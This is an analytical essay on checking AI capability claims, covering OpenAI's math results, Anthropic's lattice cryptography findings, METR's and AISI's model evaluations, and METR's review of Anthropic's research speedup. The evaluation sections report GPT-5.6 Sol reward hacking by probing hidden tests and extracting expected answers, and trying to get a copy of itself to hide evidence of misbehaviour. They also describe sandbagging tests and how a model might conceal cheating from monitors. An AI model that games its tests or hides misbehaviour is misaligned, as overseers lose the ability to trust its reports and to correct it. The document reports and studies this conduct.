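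The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The permanent uses a plus sign instead, giving 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Both formulas grow at the same rate as the table gets larger, and each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms for a table with 20 rows and columns. A shortcut gives the determinant of a table that size in only a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

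A mathematician who distrusts both companies can still compile the proofs and read the definitions. For example, they can check whether the formal statement allows negative numbers. Researchers proved in the 1980s that the permanent is hard to compute without subtraction or negative numbers, so a definition that left these out would turn a famous open problem into a much easier theorem. An expert can rule this out without following the rest of the proof or having access to either company's model.

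### What the proofs leave open about the model

A correct proof that settles an open problem is unusually strong evidence of capability, if the problem really was open. This is easiest to confirm for a well-known problem like VP ≠ VNP, because many specialists would have noticed an earlier solution. It is harder for an obscure problem, as Weil discovered.

But a proof contains little information about how its author found it. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) repeats OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten. It also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, which Leech and colleagues object to calling reasoning traces because they are compressed accounts of the attempts. Outsiders can't check whether the other prompts only stated the problem or also suggested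 a method to try, which would have left the model much less to do.

How much people guided the work is a realistic question, similar to the one about how to divide the credit between Lenat and his programs. It is most pressing for the best results, since OpenAI says that the zeta-function result did not come from its standard procedure. People rightly suspected that a chess player was hidden inside the Turk, but a similar suspicion here would be far-fetched, because OpenAI would have needed a secret staff of mathematicians who could make progress on 372 open problems.

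Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the model's design, training or failure rate. He also asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go or used Lean to correct its drafts. This matters because success with a proof checker might not carry over to subjects that have no equivalent. The objection about the failure rate was mistaken, because OpenAI had disclosed that it gave the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026).

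### 372 out of 4,000

The model made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems it tried, or 9.3%. Of those 372 results, 63% were full solutions, so it fully solved about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the total. Readers need the total to judge the model's capability, because the same 372 results would suggest a far less capable model if OpenAI had tried 400,000 problems.

There are so many problems that chance adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty in either direction to the 9.3% figure, according to the standard error formula. How OpenAI chose the problems matters much more. If it picked those that looked easiest for AI, a mathematician who brings the model their own problem should expect less than a 5.9% chance of a full solution.

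Success rates from different sets of problems are also hard to compare. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The drop to 9.3% doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, since the new problems may have been harder. When a company doesn't say how many problems it tried, people guess the number. In September 2026, a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten earlier solutions, which would be a rate of 2%.

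The number of attempts also affects how much readers should trust the papers without Lean proofs. Suppose the model failed to solve 3,664 problems but wrote a convincing, wrong paper for 1% of them. About 37 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would then be false. If OpenAI had tried only 400 problems and got the same 336 correct results, the same error rate would produce fewer than one false result on average. A Lean proof of the right statement removes nearly all of this risk, regardless of the number of attempts.

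Counting failures also raises the cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive reasoning setting. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. The model tried about 17 problems for each one it fully solved. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each full solution took the equivalent of about 51 hours and cost roughly $1,700 to $17,000. That may still be cheap for an open problem, but it is 17 times the figure a reader would take from the announcement.

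None of these calculations can be more reliable than OpenAI's count of the problems it tried. A company could make such a count checkable by publishing the list of problems before starting. If it wanted to keep the problems secret, it could publish a hash of the list instead, as IBM could have done with Deep Blue's logs. Outsiders would still have to trust that the company had not tried the problems before making the list.

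### What the lattice results meant in practice

A correct theorem can be important to mathematicians but have no practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Anthropic's cryptography results the following month raised the more urgent question of whether a proof had made widely used encryption unsafe.

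On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model had found. This kind of encryption relies on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions and is meant to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The proof-checking program Lean had checked the proofs, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

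The main result was an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and may reveal little about how much computation it takes to break a particular key. For example, n raised to the power log₂ n is quasi-polynomial. When n is 1,024, this is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, which is far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ steps of a simple exponential method but still far too many to carry out. Doubling the exponent gives 2²⁰⁰ steps, and the running time is still quasi-polynomial. Lean could therefore confirm a theorem that the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time without anyone having worked out whether it threatens a real system.

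A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined that question in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for lattice-based encryption and digital signatures. It expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to systems designed to withstand quantum computers.

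Nobody can check the panel's forecast in Lean, so an outsider who isn't a cryptographer has to rely on the panel members' competence and on whether other experts agree. On December 3 NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST has an interest in defending standards it issued, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a second independent panel's would be.

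## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and how a model can distort its own evaluation

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated on some tasks, so the result depended on how METR treated those runs: about 11 hours if it counted them as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. A passing mark on a software task means little if the model got it by extracting the expected answer, unlike a correct proof, which is correct however the model found it.

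### How METR turns test results into hours

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a set of 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take a working day or more.

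METR first times skilled people on the tasks. The people it hired had about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) instead of two and a half. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons largely unrelated to the task's length.

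METR then has the model attempt each task six times and marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time the task takes people, t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Fitting the model gives the values of h and β that best match the results. Here h is the time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half.

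The time horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, is more useful for someone who needs reliable work.

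The measure is also imprecise. In January 2026 METR (2026) warned that many people overstated its precision, and gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One reason is that few tasks are the relevant length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that progress in 2025 was on tasks lasting one to four hours, and the original set had only 14 of these.

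Estimates of the rate of improvement are more reliable than estimates of individual models' horizons, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast their horizons grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

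### A small example of rescoring

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take people 2 hours and ten that take 32 hours, once each. It solves nine of the short ones. Of the long ones, it solves one honestly, fails four, and cheats to pass the other five.

With only two task lengths, the curve passes exactly through both success rates, so the horizon is easy to work out by hand. The log odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles, and they reach zero where the chance of success is 50%.

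- For the short tasks, 9 successes out of 10 give ln 9, or 2.20.
- If cheating counts as success, the model solved 6 of the 10 long tasks, which gives ln 1.5, or 0.41.
- The value fell by 1.79 over the four doublings from 2 hours to 32, or about 0.45 per doubling.
- It needs another 0.9 doublings to reach zero, so the horizon is 32 × 2^0.9, or about 60 hours.

The same method gives much lower answers if METR treats the five cheating runs differently:

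| Treatment of the cheating runs | Success on 32-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 1 of 10 | 8 hours |
| Leave out | 1 of 5 | 11 hours |
| Count as successes | 6 of 10 | 60 hours |

The highest figure is nearly twice the length of the longest task in the test. If the model had also cheated to pass two of the four tasks it failed, and those passes counted as successes, its horizon would be about 3,700 hours. When a model passes nearly as many long tasks as short ones, its curve is almost flat, so one or two results can move the 50% point a long way.

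METR was already running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) had enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more. It had timed people on 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the set as nearly saturated by March, when Claude Opus 4.6 got a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

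### The three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also provided the model's raw reasoning traces, updated answers to a questionnaire about risks, and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report.

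METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task prohibits. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

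| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure was far outside the range the tasks could measure.

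The confidence intervals reflect the limited number of tasks and runs. They don't include the uncertainty about which treatment is right, so a reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would have thought METR knew more than it did.

Counting a cheating run as a failure is the most defensible choice for a single figure, because the model didn't do the task. But this can understate a model's ability, since it may cheat on a task it could have done honestly. Leaving those runs out can overstate its ability if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR had already fixed or removed some easily exploited tasks in January, but a more capable model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a clearer prohibition might have changed the result.

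METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. These conclusions may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support them. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but the scores came from the company whose model METR was testing, and a trend is a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it.

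Cheating had already caused a smaller problem with GPT-5.4, which METR added to its results in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the first results gave GPT-5.4 a horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The first estimate was about twice the corrected one, while the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 23 times the lowest.

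### Finding the cheats

Any cheating that METR fails to detect counts as success. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

Reasoning traces can help reveal cheating, because a model may write down its plan to exploit a flaw. But like Deep Blue's logs, a trace helps only if it was accurate when written. If a developer penalised a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to stop writing them and keep cheating. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoided training against the reasoning traces.

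METR was also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

METR accepts that if the next model appears to behave much better, it might have improved or just learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a conventional test before release can't distinguish between the two, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

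### When the score is too low

A weak test setup can make a model look less capable than it is, and a failed run may not show that the setup caused the failure.

OpenAI cites an experiment in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token budget for simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

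Even a low success rate can be worrying if attempts are cheap. Suppose an attempt costs $50 and works 2% of the time. Someone who can tell when it has worked will pay $2,500 per success on average, which may be affordable for a criminal group. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

A model's score also depends on the harness. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's long cybersecurity tests when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of earlier work as a run gets longer. METR saw a smaller effect when it moved to new testing software in January. On the same tasks, o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and a task-by-task comparison showed that its lower scores were unlikely to be due to chance.

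Safeguards can also lower a score, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that tries and fails. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when the institute was about a year old, lists getting round safeguards among the institute's ways of drawing out a model's abilities. AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve. Its most thorough tests took several weeks, so a developer that allows only a few days for testing before release limits what any evaluator can find.

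### Whether GPT-5.5 underperformed on purpose

A model might also have a reason to sandbag (deliberately underperform) if a high score would lead its developer to delay its release or remove some of its abilities.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to provoke this in GPT-5.5 by setting up a situation in which the model understood that a high score might have one of those consequences. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third test.

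Apollo then examined the reasoning traces. In 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to underperform, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It found such signs in 0% of the comparison samples. This suggests that the story about the consequences led the model to recognize the test.

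This makes the high scores less reassuring. A model may answer honestly because it recognises a test of its honesty, and might still deliberately underperform when it detects no test. Pfungst had to keep the answer from Clever Hans's questioners, but a sandbagging test has to hide its purpose from the model being tested.

The other 48% of the samples provide some reassurance, because the model got almost everything right and so must have answered correctly in nearly all of those too. But the model may still have been suspicious in those samples without writing it down in a way Apollo could recognise.

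### What AISI's hardest cyber test showed

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for testing attacks. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

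AISI had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, but a customer using the public versions might not get the same help. The network had no active defenders, who in a real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it. A setup error also made the task easier by giving the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The test was also harder because AISI deliberately didn't plant a weakness, which designers of such tests often do so that at least one route to success exists. The models found routes AISI hadn't planned. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the setup error also can't explain why it failed where the newer models succeeded.

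Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do this about one time in twenty, so Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78%. This estimate would be less certain if AISI had excluded unfinished runs because the model was stuck, rather than because of a technical fault.

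The evidence supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and some unplanned initial access, can reliably break into this hardened but undefended network. It doesn't show that the model could break into a company whose security staff are watching. That would be sensible to test next.

### Matching the test to the claim

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which kind of claim they are testing, because a setup that suits one kind can be wrong for another.

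| Claim | Setup that OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance |
| A model's safeguards can resist an attack | The strongest credible attack for the type of attacker in question, within a stated budget |

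The playbook also asks evaluators to check for five things that can distort a score: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and sandbagging. When evaluators reject a success because of reward hacking, they should show readers which success they rejected, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. METR did some of this a month later when it published all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

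OpenAI describes METR's time horizon as an example of the second kind of test, a standard comparison between models. That helps explain why it was hard to use for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a model can fully automate AI research is a question of the first kind, and answering "no" requires a serious attempt to get the model's best performance. METR does adjust its harness for each model, using a separate group of tasks, but the need to keep results comparable between models limits how much it can adjust.

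The advice is mostly sound, but OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models. It asks evaluators to run at least one baseline for its models in Codex, which is reasonable because many customers use Codex. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's models may be better adapted to Codex, so evaluators who follow this suggestion should repeat the comparison in at least one other harness.

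### METR's November update

METR introduced harder tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

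Measuring how long people take to complete longer tasks requires many hours of skilled work. In the original study, people succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer sets of tasks (286 of 558). At that rate, METR would need about six attempts to time three successful completions of a 27-hour task. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the six attempts would take 162 hours.

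Automatic marking creates another difficulty because developers can train models on almost any kind of task that a computer can mark. Models may therefore become unusually good at these tasks compared with ordinary work. METR wrote in January that avoiding this would essentially mean building more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, "which is hard".

METR has therefore added tasks that require human judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks may be closer to real research, but an outsider can't repeat the scoring by running a program, and different judges might disagree.

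The most serious criticism of the time horizon is that it greatly exaggerates how much real work models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published the day after METR's update, compared METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from another index of AI capability, so some of the gap may come from that estimate.

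METR had acknowledged most of this problem in January. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people it times are new to them, while most professionals know their projects well. Kwa and colleagues had found that, on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. By that measure, a model with an 18-hour horizon could do about what an experienced insider does in one to four hours. This could explain much of Naam's gap.

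METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, but improved on them about as fast as on tidier ones. If that were still true, the horizons would be too long but would still show how quickly models were improving.

Naam disputes this too, citing figures that show OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. The figures cover only four months at one company, and OpenAI's staff may have given the models harder work as time went on. METR could test the objection by giving the same series of models a fixed set of real projects and having the code's maintainers set the times and judge the results.

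## METR's team inside Anthropic and what readers could not see

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers of its own models, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Between August and October, a METR team reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate the speedup. METR published its estimate in November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

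### Why testing the models was not enough

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, to about twice its normal pace. If AI speeds up the building of better AI, each model may arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check it. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, the company was less confident in this rating than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems.

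Outsiders could not check the claim by testing a released model, because a test would not show how good each internal model was, when staff got it, or how much computing power and how many people went into it. They would need this information because the claim compares Anthropic's actual pace with the pace it would have had without AI.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 from outside, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably run research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and more information from Anthropic to be confident. Even a precise answer would not have settled the August claim, because a model that can't run a project alone might still double the speed of the people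 who do.

Some people have tried to estimate the speedup from figures Anthropic has published. The company said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming each line was as useful as before. That is a large assumption, because AI may use more lines for the same task or write code that people would not have bothered to write. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

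Self-reports are no more reliable. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

### METR's earlier reviews

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year. In its 2025 review of a report on whether Claude might sabotage the company's work, METR saw both the redacted and unredacted text and judged the redactions justified on balance. For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed. That report had only five redactions, each with a footnote, so readers could see where text was missing.

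METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's updated review. In its original review, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the survey's size and wording and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which matters because each answer in a survey of 16 is worth about six percentage points. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all said no, as many as 17% of staff might have disagreed.

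METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. A reader who saw only the two conclusions would have missed how weak Anthropic's evidence was. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. The factor-of-two claim addresses this possibility.

Anthropic sometimes had the power to block a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication and redact any part. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But even a rarely used veto can mislead readers, because they see only the reviews that were published. Four favourable reviews are weaker evidence if a fifth might have been blocked. The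 publication of the critical May review is some evidence that Anthropic was willing to allow unfavourable findings to be published.

### The terms inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it could still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

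The study of Anthropic's pace had started well before this announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates it from August 12 to October 29, so about nine of its eleven weeks had passed by October 15. The equivalent of about two and a half people worked on it full-time over that period, which is roughly half a year of one person's time.

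METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and data on computing, headcount and how staff used AI, and it conducted about fifteen interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, Brinsa notes, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's records being accurate, although the interviews gave it some chance of noticing serious errors.

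Anthropic did not pay for the work. Donations fund METR, which does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

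### How much faster

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, a speedup of 1.9 would mean that it now rose by 19. Bot Mutiny gives the results of several versions of this comparison:

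| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about question difficulty. When METR tried other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate fell as low as 1.1, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A speedup of 1.1 would be negligible, so the benchmarks alone are fairly weak evidence that the pace has doubled.

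METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less adapted to benchmarks than its competitors' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive.

METR could also date a model by the day most employees got it, so the data included models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. Adding the internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes that argument much harder to sustain.

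Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A project also speeds up by less than its researchers do if part of it is waiting. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of work by researchers and five of waiting for a training run. If the researchers work 12 times faster, the project still takes about five and a half days. Even if their work took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

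A productivity claim can also be much stronger than it seems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a reported fourfold gain at Anthropic. Taken literally, the gain would mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking and going to meetings. Redwood's author considered that very unlikely.

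### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's "less than two" in August and METR's "about two" in November measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that Anthropic was wrong. Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's pace with an earlier period, and things other than AI had also changed since then. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

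METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it, and Anthropic's own staff had no agreed view. The 80% guess allows a rough estimate of how much AI has sped up progress. If Anthropic's models used to improve by 10 points a year and now improve by 20, an overall speedup of 2, AI contributes 8 of the 10 extra points. Without those 8 points the pace would be 12 points a year, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall speedup is 1.3, and 2.1 if it is 3. These estimates of AI's effect should all be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025.

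METR's estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim being either true or false. The dates also differ, because the Risk Report covered events only up to July 15.

A better check is to compare the public Risk Report with the private version, which METR could read. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

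The public sentence was true for that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, and most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that Anthropic was well below 2. Anthropic's view that its estimate was probably too high is a reasonable defence of the wording, but it would have been a stronger defence if the public could have read both that view and the admission that followed it.

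METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low and finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the study, wrote after reading it that the threshold seemed to have been crossed by November.

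### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. It listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets from the same amount of computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster.

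That reason is plausible. A rival that knew where Anthropic's research was getting stuck, and which improvements had worked, could save a lot of time. But the same details would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Mowshowitz lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottleneck, and then notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, because another competent team with the same data might have reached a different estimate. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

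METR's account is similar to Christopher Chabris's assurance that nobody in the control room had helped Deep Blue. METR is a credible witness and had a much better view than Chabris, but nobody else can examine what it saw. Because METR has the right to say where redactions mattered, readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them acceptable if they were necessary to get the study. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give Congress access to the evidence without the company's permission,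 although members would need expert help to interpret it.

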